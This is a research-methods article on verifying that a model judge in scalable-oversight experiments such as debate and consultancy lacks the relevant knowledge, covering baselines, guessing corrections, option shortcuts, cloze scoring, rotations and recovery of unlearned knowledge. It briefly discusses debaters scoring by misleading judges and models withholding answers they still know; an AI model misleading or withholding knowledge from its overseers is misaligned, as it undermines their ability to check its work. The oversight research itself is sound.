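# Checking that a model judge lacks the relevant knowledge before an oversight experiment

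## Why an oversight experiment needs a judge that does not know the answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. The ratings are useful only if the rater can tell a right answer from one that merely looks right. An oversight protocol is a procedure in which stronger models inform a weaker judge, either a person or a model, so that the judge can reach verdicts it could not have reached alone. In the best-known protocol, debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one.

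An experiment on such a protocol counts how often the judge ends up right, but that count means little if the judge already knew the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that without knowing what judges believed before the debate, nobody can say whether their accuracy afterwards comes from the debate or from earlier knowledge. For human judges, researchers can look for people outside the field. Language models are trained on a large share of what people have published, so researchers who need a model without the relevant knowledge have to find or make one, and then check that the knowledge is missing.

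### Sandwiching

Experimenters need the right answers to score a judge, but scalable oversight concerns cases in which nobody has them. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries, with the model's help, to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Her running example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Laypeople would have to get good advice from it without consulting a doctor, and doctors would grade the result only at the end.

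Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) put a simplified version into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions and replaced the experts with an existing answer key. Most later experiments share this design, in which stronger models advise a weak judge and only the experimenters have the right answers.

Their study also contains an early case of judges who knew too much. Five people answered exam questions, and five others answered questions on stories they had too little time to read. In each group, one person did far better than the rest without help from the model: 84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. Each group still had four other people, but replacing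 a model judge with another copy would not help, since every copy has the same knowledge.

Model judges are nevertheless common. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used them in place of the weaker group of humans because models cost less and allow faster iteration.

### Debate and consultancy on one question

In an invented example, the coastal town of Tarnsund closed its harbour bridge, a suspension bridge about sixty years old, in March 2025. The experimenters know that the cause was corrosion in the main cables. They ask the judge whether it was that or a crack in the foundation of the east tower. A judge that guesses will be right half the time. This is the chance level, which is 1/k for a question with k options.

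Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their procedure, applied to the bridge, goes as follows.

1. The judge reads the question and both options, and states a probability for each before seeing any argument.
2. The experimenters assign the options at random to two debaters, who write their opening statements at the same time. One cites an inspection that found broken wires in the cables. The other claims that divers had reported a crack the autumn before.
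3. The judge reads both statements, asks a question (who ordered the inspection, and when?) and revises the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn, each free to attack what the other has written.
5. The judge either asks for another round or stops, and the last probabilities stand as the verdict.

The judge's score in that study was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at 90% for corrosion, the correct answer, after two continuations scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. A judge who gives 50/50 at the start and stops scores −1. Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final probability on that debater's option, so the debater for the crack, the wrong answer, scores well by misleading the judge. The argument for debate depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

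Versions with model judges are usually simpler. Kenton and colleagues used three rounds by default and had the judge read the finished transcript and then answer, without asking questions.

In consultancy, the experimenters assign a single adviser, the consultant, to argue for the right or the wrong option with equal probability. The judge questions the consultant for several rounds and then chooses an option. Kenton and colleagues ran every question both ways, so for the bridge, the consultant argues for corrosion in one session and for the crack in another. A judge that always believes the consultant therefore scores exactly 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the rater cannot tell true outputs from false ones and hears only from a single unreliable expert.

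Now suppose the judge remembers the closure from a news report. It can pick corrosion after the debate, after either consultancy, or without any conversation, so the experiment has measured its memory.

### Hiding a text, and why that is not enough

The older way to keep a judge uninformed is to give the debaters a document and withhold it from the judge. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* remarks that repeatable settings for sandwiching are hard to devise. A long story supplies one, because people who have read it count as experts and everyone else as non-experts. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The judge saw none of the story except short passages that the debaters quoted and the software marked as genuine. The judges did start out uninformed, with opening probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. *Debating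 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied the same design to model debaters and model judges.

Michael and colleagues noticed a flaw in this design when the judge is a model. Their stories are in the public domain and probably in the training data of large models, so a model judge might recall the plot instead of relying on the debate. One remedy is to write new text for the experiment. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small experiment published as a blog post, a model generated page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, which no judge could have seen in training. The debaters argued over questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy.

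A more basic objection to hiding a text from the judge is that, even if none of it leaks, the judge lacks only that one document. If the debaters have the Tarnsund inspection report and the judge does not, the judge still knows what a suspension cable is, how salt water corrodes steel and what sort of evidence an engineer would want, so it can weigh every quotation it sees. A person overseeing a system that understands some science much better than they do would lack that kind of background knowledge too, and would often have no authenticated quotations to rely on. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in ability, including factual knowledge, and not only from a text that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues concede that their design covers only a limited kind of expertise gap.

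A weaker model used as the judge may still know the answer if nothing is hidden from it. When Carro and colleagues used this approach with questions on little-known technologies, one of their judges, GPT-5.2, chose correctly about 85% of the time before any debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), null results for debate are especially common when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a training method, raises the related concern that its judge and the model under supervision had learned from similar data, which is unlike the position of a human supervising a superhuman system. A judge can also be too weak to benefit much from the arguments, as Kenton and colleagues suspect of their weakest judge, the small model Gemma 7B.

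What researchers want, then, is a judge that follows an argument well and has a hole in its knowledge where the answers would be.

### Three ways to make such a judge

Unlearning starts from a finished model that has the knowledge and changes it until the knowledge no longer shows. In the Tarnsund example, researchers take a model trained on the news from the town and train it further so that it stops giving the reason for the closure, while its other abilities stay roughly the same. The method takes comparatively little compute and can target a chosen subject. However, the further training may only keep the fact out of the model's answers while leaving it stored in the model. Fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, can often make the model give the fact again, and *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) presents a method designed to make such recovery harder.

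In data exclusion, researchers filter out documents about the closure from the training data and train a new model on the rest. If the filter catches them all, the model has no knowledge of the closure to recover. But a filter that searches for the town's name will miss an article about "the crossing that shut in March", and training a capable model from scratch is expensive.

A knowledge cutoff is the date when a model's training data should end. A model with a December 2024 cutoff should be unaware of a closure in March 2025, without any retraining. This approach works only for new facts, and even then it can fail, because the training data may include later text or an engineer may have warned about the cables in 2023.

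### Four things that "the judge does not know" can mean

Suppose researchers have produced a judge in one of these ways and report that it does not know why the bridge closed. They could mean any of four things, and each needs a different check.

| Meaning | What it implies for the Tarnsund judge | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge does not say the answer | Asked plainly, it does no better than a guesser | Baseline accuracy, the share of right answers before any argument |
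| Nobody can prompt it to say the answer | It still guesses after a rewording, a change in the order of the options or a few solved examples | Consistency and few-shot tests |
| Its activations do not carry the answer | The numbers that the network computes while reading the question do not point to corrosion | Probes, simple readouts that researchers fit to those numbers |
| Its weights do not contain the answer | Training on other facts about the bridge does not bring the corrosion back | Fine-tuning on related facts |

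All four claims are about many questions at once. On a single two-option question, a judge that does not know the answer is right half the time by guessing, so we learn little from one right answer.

The first meaning covers only one way of asking. The second covers every prompt that does not itself give the answer away. It is much harder to establish, because however many prompts have failed, a single one that reliably gets the right answer would refute it. The third can be false while the first two are true, because a model may compute the right answer internally and still output the wrong one, for example when unlearning has altered only the last steps. It can also be true for the plain question but false for a more detailed one, since a cue in the prompt may trigger an association that the plain question does not. The fourth is the strongest, because if the weights hold no trace of the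 fact, there is nothing for a prompt or a probe to find. But nobody can read billions of weights like a document, so the evidence for this meaning is always indirect.

A judge that was supposed to have no relevant knowledge may still have residual knowledge, either expressed or suppressed. Expressed knowledge shows in the judge's ordinary answers and so raises its baseline accuracy. Suppressed knowledge does not show there, but prompts, fine-tuning or some other intervention can bring it back. Bowman and colleagues offer a reason to count suppressed knowledge as knowledge. They call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a few examples in the prompt or some fine-tuning, makes it perform well. They had the strong model in mind, but the definition can also apply to the judge.

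Suppressed knowledge matters here because a debate can bring it out. The transcript is a long prompt full of related facts, such as broken wires, salt air and the date of an inspection. A judge that could not name the cause when asked plainly may recall it while reading, and the experimenters will then credit the debaters with what the judge recalled. How thoroughly the judge must lack the knowledge therefore depends on the experiment. If the judge only reads transcripts, the second meaning matters most, and knowledge that only fine-tuning can recover is a lesser danger. If the experimenters also train the judge, as Kenton and colleagues suggest doing to make models better at judging debates, that training could revive the answers, and the fourth meaning becomes the relevant one.

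A judge may also be able to work out a fact it never learned. The model with the 2024 cutoff has read nothing about the closure, but it knows that the bridge is old, hangs from steel cables and stands over salt water, so it may reasonably think corrosion likelier than a cracked foundation. Over many such questions, it will score above chance without remembering any of the answers. We can't tell from baseline accuracy whether the advantage comes from inference or memory, and a probe may well find a lean towards corrosion too. To separate the two, we need to compare the judge with a second model that has similar general knowledge but certainly never met the facts. If the second model scores as high, reasoning is enough to explain the first one's score.

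Experimenters can also choose questions that make the right answer harder to infer. For the wrong option, Michael and colleagues used the answer that earlier readers of the story had most often marked as the best distractor. But experimenters cannot sensibly remove the judge's general knowledge as well, because a judge that knows nothing about steel or salt water has no way to tell which debater's argument makes sense.

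## Accuracy before any argument is shown

The simplest check on a judge is its baseline accuracy, which should be near chance. But a judge can score well simply because one option reads like a right answer, or badly because the procedure that removed its knowledge also damaged its ability to use what it reads. Experimenters can separate these causes by varying what the judge sees.

### Four versions of the same question

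Suppose the bridge question has four options: corrosion in the main cables, a crack in the foundation of the east tower, a collision with a ship, and a lack of money for repairs. The experimenters can ask the judge this question in four ways.

| Condition | What the Tarnsund judge sees | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The four causes, without the question | Whether the wording gives the answer away |
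| Question with options | The question and the four causes | Baseline accuracy |
| Question with options and a source text | The same, plus an inspection report that names the corroded cables | Whether the judge can use information in front of it |
| Free response | The question alone | Whether the judge can produce the answer without seeing it |

Baseline accuracy is measured with the question and its options, because the judge will also have both when it reads a debate. The other three scores help to explain the baseline. If a judge scores 60% with the question and 55% without it, most of its advantage over guessing comes from the wording of the options. If it scores 25% with the question and 95% once the inspection report is added, it lacks the answers but can use the information it is given, which is what the experimenters want. If adding the report only raises its score from 25% to 30%,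 it can barely use that information. Debaters could then do little to help it, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that debate had failed.

Free response tests recall, while the versions with options also reward recognition. A judge that writes "storm damage" when asked why the bridge closed may still pick the correct answer, corrosion, from a list. A poor free-response score therefore doesn't show that the judge lacks the relevant knowledge, because the debaters will show it the right answer. A good score is strong evidence of knowledge when the answer is a name or a date, since a guesser would almost never get it right. Someone also has to mark the written answers and decide how to treat "I don't know". Training can teach a model to decline questions it could answer, so the instructions should ask for a best guess every time.

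### Correcting for lucky guesses

A judge that scores 31% on four-option questions beats a guesser by six points. To turn this into an estimate of what it knows, suppose that it knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and 1/k of the others, so

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k

and therefore

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

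For our judge this is (0.31 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.06/0.75 = 0.08, so it can answer about 8% of the questions without guessing. On a 100-question test, it would answer 8 questions this way and guess on the other 92, getting 23 of those right.

A small amount of knowledge is harder to detect when questions have fewer options. On two-option questions, the same judge would score 0.08 + 0.92/2 = 54%, only four points above chance, which is easier to mistake for luck, especially if the test is short. Many debate experiments use two options because there are two debaters. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, reduced multiple-choice questions to the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random.

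The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but knowledge is often partial. A judge that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, will score 50%. The formula then gives a known share of 33%, although the judge isn't confident of any answer. The figure is still useful as a summary of how far the judge is from guessing, but it isn't a literal count of known facts. The formula also assumes that a judge without the right answer guesses evenly, so it fails if the wording of the options helps the judge or if mistaken beliefs steer it towards wrong answers.

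### When the options give the answer away

People who write multiple-choice tests tend to take more care over the right answer than the wrong ones, so it is often longer or more precise. A model that has seen many such tests can exploit this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Deep Ignorance*, where they trained models on text without certain parts of biology and needed to check that the knowledge was missing. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

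O'Brien and colleagues then ran the options-only condition on three larger models. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. They included Llama 3.3 partly to address the possibility that models remembered the test from training, since its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and the test came out in March 2024. It had the highest score of the three, so the shortcuts were probably in the options themselves.

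All three models were right on 405 of the questions, or about 32%. Three independent guessers would all be right on about 20 questions, or 1/64 of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 as questions with shortcuts and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Their own model, trained on unfiltered data, scored 52.79% on the full test, 73.33% on the removed questions and 43.20% on the robust subset. By the guessing formula, the known share is 37% on the full test and 24% on the robust subset.

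The repair is incomplete. Llama 3.3's published score of 54.67% comes to 696 right answers. Subtracting the 405 excluded questions leaves 291, about 34% of the robust subset and still well above 25%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. A judge as good as Llama 3.3 at guessing from the options could therefore score 34% on the robust subset without seeing the questions, which is about what the models trained on filtered data scored there. Those models are much smaller and may be worse at finding shortcuts, so the match doesn't prove that they knew nothing, but it does mean that 25% may be the wrong floor.

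A better floor is the judge's own options-only score on the same questions. If we call that score *o* and assume that the judge falls back on the wording whenever it doesn't know the answer, we can put *o* in place of 1/k:

s = (accuracy − o) / (1 − o).

If a judge scores 60% on four-option questions and 46% on the options alone, the ordinary formula gives a known share of 47% and the adjusted one gives 26%. The adjusted figure can be too low, because subject knowledge also helps with the options alone. For example, an engineer who sees four statements about suspension cables, only one of them true, can pick the true one without seeing the question. Removing questions that strong models can answer from the options alone has the same drawback, because the models answer some of those questions using subject knowledge. I expect the true share to lie between 26% and 47%.

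How much the source of a judge's baseline accuracy matters depends on what the experimenters want to learn. If they only want to know how much a debate could improve the judge's accuracy, the source is irrelevant, because a judge that starts at 80% by picking longer answers has as little room to improve as one that starts there from memory. If they want to show that unlearning or data exclusion has worked, they need to know whether the accuracy comes from memory or from a shortcut. For a debate experiment, it is best to avoid the problem by choosing questions with no usable shortcut, which also gives the judge less reason to ignore the arguments.

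### Hiding the other options

O'Brien and colleagues also built a cloze version of the test, in which the model completes a text and never sees the options side by side. This comes close to free response, but nobody has to mark the answers. For the bridge, it would work as follows.

1. The prompt contains the question and then the word "Answer:", with no list of causes.
2. The experimenters append one of the four causes and read off the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word).
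3. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities and divide by the number of tokens.
4. They repeat this for the other three causes. The cause with the highest result counts as the model's answer.

The third step divides by the number of tokens because each extra token lowers the total log probability, which would otherwise favor short answers. Suppose that each word is one token. "Corrosion in the main cables" has five tokens, and their log probabilities sum to −10, or −2.0 per token. "A crack in the foundation of the east tower" has nine, which sum to −16.2, or −1.8 per token. Corrosion has the higher total, but the crack has the higher average. One weakness of the method is that the choice of scoring rule can decide the answer, as it does here, and a phrase can score highest simply because it is ordinary English.

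Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these, which left 1,076. They tested their own models and several openly available ones on both subsets.

| Model | All questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
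| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

Every model loses accuracy from left to right across the table, and Llama 3.1 loses 26 points in all. Some of that loss comes from removing shortcuts, but a cloze test is also harder for a model that does know something, because it can't compare the options and eliminate the bad ones. Gemma 3 is nine points ahead of O'Brien and colleagues' model on the robust subset, but the two are level on the cloze subset. We can't tell from the table whether the nine points come from shortcuts that survived the repair or from real knowledge that the cloze test misses.

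A debate judge sees both answers next to each other, so knowledge that helps it only when it can compare options will also help it in the experiment. A cloze score near chance is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a score near chance on the question with options. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were at chance on the cloze subset but not on the robust one, so reporting only the cloze score would make them look more ignorant than the robust subset suggests.

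A low score can also mean that a model is unfamiliar with the format. This is a real risk with data exclusion, because a filter may remove practice questions along with the facts. To check for it, O'Brien and colleagues trained both an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so a lack of practice with the format did not explain the filtered model's lower score. Rewording the questions and reordering the options can also change a score, and these effects need separate tests.

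### Whether the judge can still use what it reads

The baseline test has two parts. The first checks that the judge's accuracy is near chance before it sees any argument, and the second checks whether its accuracy rises when it is given a text that contains the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues made a set of 1,000 questions for this purpose. They gave a language model the abstracts of biology papers and had it write one multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to know the answer already, and non-experts to find the question hard on its own but trivial with the abstract. Each question could then be used as a closed-book test, without the abstract, or an open-book test, with it.

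The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of texts on a chosen subject. Models trained this way did badly even though the answer was on the page. This helped with the researchers' aim of keeping people from using openly released models to cause harm, but it would disqualify a model as a judge. The model would stay near chance whatever the debaters wrote, because a debate on the subject consists of the kind of text it can no longer process. Its closed-book score alone would not reveal this problem and would make it look like an ideal judge.

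Kenton and colleagues had a comparable condition for their tasks with a hidden article, in which the judge saw the full article along with the question and the two answers. All four of their judge models were more accurate this way than under any oversight protocol. The condition is also a useful ceiling, because a judge is unlikely to do better when it gets the article's content through debaters than when it reads the article itself.

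The results for Gemma 7B, their weakest judge, show that passing this test is not enough. It did best when it could read the article, so it could take information from a text, but it did no better after a debate than with the question alone. A judge may be able to find an answer in an article that states it, yet fail to find it in a debate, where half of the text argues for something false. Ruling out this weakness requires a further trial, with debates on subjects the judge was never meant to forget. If the judge does well on those and badly on the target subject, general weakness does not explain the bad result.

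### Baselines in debate experiments

Kenton and colleagues ran a separate condition on the same questions as the debates, in which the judge received only the question and two answers, with no examples or help. When the debaters had an article, the researchers expected a judge without it to have poor accuracy, except on questions that don't really require the article. They noted that BoolQ, one of their three sets of questions with articles, might contain such questions.

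Debate beat consultancy on the tasks without a hidden article, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It would have looked like a success there if it had not also been compared with the judges' unaided answers. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than alone (p = 0.037), but Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate alone, and the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, so it presumably had little to learn from them.

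There are two opposing objections to this comparison. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls the unaided judge a weak baseline because it sees less information than a judge who reads a debate. Some of the gain may come from the extra information, which a different protocol might have supplied just as well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison is unfair to debate. Developers tune their models mostly on direct questions, so the baseline tests a judge on its most practised format, while debate is unfamiliar to it. Both objections concern using the baseline to measure what a protocol adds, and neither makes it less useful for finding out what the judge already knew.

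Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also score the unaided judge more finely than by counting right answers. They take the probabilities that the judge reports and compute log(p of the right answer) − log(p of the wrong answer). A judge that gives each answer 50% scores 0, and one that puts 80% on the right answer scores about 1.39. A judge that leans only slightly, always putting 52% on the right answer, has an accuracy of 100% but scores only 0.08. Accuracy and this score together are more informative about how much a judge knows than either one alone.

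Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer during the debate session, before the first argument. The judge sees the topic and two statements, says which one is correct and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate it answers again. Unlike a separate condition, this lets researchers see which way the judges moved. In the debates with human judges, 21% of people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, the figures were 20% and 23%, so many judges changed their answers but accuracy barely changed. However, people may be slower to give up an answer once they have committed to it.

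The questions covered ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) and exascale computing. Commercial models answered most of them correctly before seeing any argument. GPT-5.2 scored 85%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84% before consultancy and 85% before debate, GPT-4o scored 86%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Three small open models scored between 68% and 74%. The guessing formula converts the commercial models' scores to known shares of roughly 69% to 86%. Debate can raise accuracy this high only a little, but can lower it a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, although the change was not statistically significant.

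It isn't clear that the models knew the particular facts. In all ten topics, the true general position is that the technology works or the discovery is real, and the false one is that it doesn't or isn't. The two statements in each pair follow these positions. In the pair about a supercomputer called Frontier, for example, it is the first public exascale machine in the true statement and a slower machine that paved the way for exascale computing in the false one. A judge could do very well by always choosing the statement in which the technology exists. Carro and colleagues matched the statements in length and detail to keep judges from choosing by length. But an options-only test could not expose the pattern in the positions, because each statement is a complete claim and the options alone contain nearly everything in the full question.

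Human judges started much lower. The 92 people in the debate group were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate about the same question, compared with 51% for the consultancy group and 48% for all human judges in the study. The groups had not yet been treated differently, so the debate group's low start may be partly bad luck. The study's main result is that this group's accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debate. People whose first guesses were unlucky tend to do better on a second try even without help, so the 16-point gain may be a somewhat high estimate of debate's effect.

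### Why a score near chance can mislead

Because the models knew too much, Carro and colleagues tried to make some of them start from the wrong answer. They put a general belief in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Half of the Claude Sonnet 4 judges received the true general position on each topic and half received the false one. In the debate experiment, judges given the true position chose the right statement 91.41% of the time and those given the false position did so 13.13% of the time, for an average of 52.27%.

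The judges averaged 52.27% on two-option questions because half of them scored far above chance and the half with the false belief scored far below it. This average doesn't show that they lacked the relevant knowledge, since the same model scored 85% without the added belief and the prompt removed nothing from its weights. The guessing formula gives a known share of under 5%, but it assumes that a judge without the right answer guesses, and these judges were not guessing. For the half with the false belief, it gives a known share of −74%, which is impossible and a clear sign that the assumption failed.

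Averaging the two halves also hid the effect of the debates. After the debates, accuracy was 93.43% on the first half and 8.08% on the second. The halves had moved further apart, but their average, 50.75%, had barely changed. Under consultancy the halves moved closer together, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% on the first and rising from 11% to 21% on the second, and the average again changed little.

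Carro and colleagues knew which judges had received which belief. Someone testing a judge made by unlearning has no such labels, and a single model might answer correctly on subjects that the unlearning missed and avoid the right answer on subjects that it hit. Breaking the score down by subject can reveal this. Allowing for luck, a model that is guessing will score near chance on every subject, while a mixed one will score near 100% on some and near zero on others. Stated confidence is a weaker clue. The Claude judges averaged 85 out of 100 on the questions where their accuracy was 52%, which is unexpectedly high for a model that is guessing. But some models report high confidence whatever they know, such as Gemma 3 4B, which stayed above 93 in every condition.

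A judge whose accuracy stays well below chance (1/k with k options) over a long test must be choosing on the basis of something connected with the truth, because a guesser would score that low only by extraordinary luck. With two options, such a low score is as informative as a high one. Reversing every choice of the 13% group would give 87% accuracy. With four options, a low score is less informative. Even if a judge never picks the right answer, ruling out its choice and guessing among the other three gives only 33% accuracy. The most extreme case in the study was Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 0% under a combination of a false belief, an invented personality and a direct change to its activations.

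In such a case, the judge may know the right answer and withhold it, which would be suppressed knowledge. Carro and colleagues concede that their prompted judges may have been following instructions more than revising beliefs. Or the judge may simply be mistaken. Among the people in the debate group, those who held the false general belief were right only 20% of the time, because the wrong statements were written to fit that belief. A mistaken judge still differs from an uninformed one. Its existing belief has to be changed, which may be harder or easier than teaching it something new, and a judge that starts at 20% accuracy has far more room to improve than one that starts at 50%.

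A second model that was never exposed to the facts can help researchers separate inference from memory, and can also help them tell whether a judge that scores below chance is withholding answers it knows or making mistakes. If the second model also scores below chance, the wrong options are probably attractive to anyone with ordinary general knowledge, and the experimenters should rewrite them. If the second model scores at chance and only the treated judge scores below it, the treatment has probably taught the judge to avoid the right answers, which it can do only if it can still identify them.

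## Changing the wording, the order and the examples

Baseline accuracy measures how well the judge answers one version of each question. A judge that scores near chance on that version might still answer correctly if the question were reworded or preceded by a few solved examples. Experimenters can test for this by changing only the judge's prompt, which requires no access to its weights and little compute.

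### One question in eight versions

The table shows how three invented judges might answer different versions of the Tarnsund question. One guesses, one remembers the closure, and one has learned a false report about the east tower. Each rotation moves the first option to the bottom and the others up one place, so over four arrangements each option appears once in every position.

| Version | Guesser | Judge that remembers | Misinformed judge |
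|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Ship | Corrosion | Crack |
| Options rotated once | Corrosion | Corrosion | Crack |
| Options rotated twice | Money | Corrosion | Crack |
| Options rotated three times | Ship | Corrosion | Crack |
| Reworded: "What made the authorities shut the bridge?" | Crack | Corrosion | Crack |
| Translated into Norwegian | Money | Corrosion | Crack |
| Negated: "True or false: the cables were not the reason" | True | False | True |
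| Entailed: "Was the fault above or below the waterline?" | Above | Above | Below |

In the original order, the guesser and the misinformed judge both answer incorrectly, so that version alone can't distinguish them. Across all eight versions, the guesser's answers vary, the judge that remembers keeps choosing the correct answer, and the misinformed judge keeps choosing the crack.

Each change exposes a different weakness in the plain question. Rotating the answer options reveals a judge that favors a particular position. Rewording and translation can reveal knowledge that unlearning has suppressed only for particular words, such as the English name of the bridge. The entailed question never mentions corrosion, so it may still detect the knowledge in a judge that has only learned to avoid that word. However, a guesser gets it right half the time, and answering it takes a step of reasoning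 that a weak judge may fail. A judge that knows the answer may also fail the negated question because it mishandles the word "not".

Written answers can show the same patterns. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts the responses of unlearned models into correct recall, plausible but false content, and fabricated or incoherent text. A judge that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as "a cracked foundation", is probably misinformed, while one that names a storm, then a fire, then a strike is probably guessing.

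A judge can consistently choose the correct answer without remembering it. It may have inferred the answer, or it may always pick the longest option, which happens to be correct and stays the longest however the options are rotated.

### Right in every rotation

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counted a question as known to a model only if the model answered it correctly in all *k* rotations of its *k* options. This rule was meant to remove lucky guesses and the effects of option position. With four options, a model that guesses independently each time has a (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 chance of getting all four rotations right, so about four out of 1,000 guessed questions would pass.

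Real models rarely guess independently. The next table compares three judges that know none of the answers to 1,000 four-option questions. The third benefits because the longest option is right 46% of the time, a flaw O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP-Bio.

| Rotations answered correctly | Independent guesser | Always picks the first option | Always picks the longest option |
|---|---|---|---|
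| 0 of 4 | 316 | 0 | 540 |
| 1 of 4 | 422 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 0 | 460 |

The judge that always picks the first option is right exactly once per question, so its average accuracy is 25%, the same as the guesser's, but it never passes the rule. The judge that picks the longest option passes 460 times. A judge can therefore have a pass rate above 1/256 without the relevant knowledge, and a pass rate of zero may only mean that the judge chose its answers by position.

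The order of the options can affect a model judge's choice. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed model judges 60 pairs of answers in both orders. The two answers in each pair met the same requirements, so neither was better. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs, compared with about 30 expected from independent coin tosses. Yet when one answer met five more requirements than the other, the same model always chose the better one. Position seems to determine the choice when the judge has little else to go on, as when it lacks the relevant knowledge. An appendix to *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes unlearned models' WMDP scores as unstable when the options change order.

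The rule also misses weak knowledge. A judge that picks the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the order, will pass the rule on only 0.7⁴ = 24% of questions. Dingeto acknowledges that the rule discards questions that a model does not answer robustly. That did little harm in a study that needed questions the model certainly knew. But an oversight experiment needs questions the judge does *not* know, and failing the rule doesn't show that the judge lacks the knowledge. Comparing the full distribution with the guesser's column is more informative. Too many questions answered correctly in three or four orders suggest partial knowledge or a shortcut, and too many answered correctly in exactly one order suggest position bias.

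Two-option questions have only two orders, so a judge that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. Asking each question in four wordings and both orders gives eight versions, which would lower that rate to (1/2)⁸ = 1/256 if the guesses were independent. But a slight preference for one answer will show up in all four wordings, so a judge without the relevant knowledge will usually pass more often than that.

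### When a higher score only means more answers

Other changes to the prompt are meant for elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show as much of its knowledge as possible. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried about 40 prompts on models that had been through one of two unlearning methods. LLMU trains a model away from texts on the target subject. RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the model's activations on such texts towards a random vector. Some prompts put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics, before the real question. Others turned the question into a poem or a conversation, replaced its technical terms, translated it or put filler text before it.

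Doshi and Stickland reported that such simple changes could raise accuracy more than tenfold. The table gives their results for WMDP-Bio, on which the two original models scored 66% and 71%.

| Model and method | Plain score | Best score with a changed prompt | Correct among answered, plain | Correct among answered, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 25.4% (Bengali) | 68.9% | 33.3% |
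| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 29.3% (Hindi) | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 37.4% (Hindi) | 59.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 21.3% (five mathematics questions) | 29.6% | 30.4% |

The tenfold rise is in the third row. The only other one also came from a Llama model with LLMU, on questions about cybersecurity. The plain score of 3% is far below chance because the model answered only about 5% of the questions. With the Hindi translation it answered about 77%, though its accuracy on the questions it answered fell. The resulting score of 37% is well above chance, so the model clearly had residual knowledge, but most of the rise came from answering more often. In the other three rows, even the best prompt brought the score only to around 25%, which is what guessing would give.

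Picking the best of 40 prompts also inflates the score through luck. On 1,273 questions, the best of 40 runs of random guessing would score about 28%. Experimenters can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the prompt and reporting its score on the other half.

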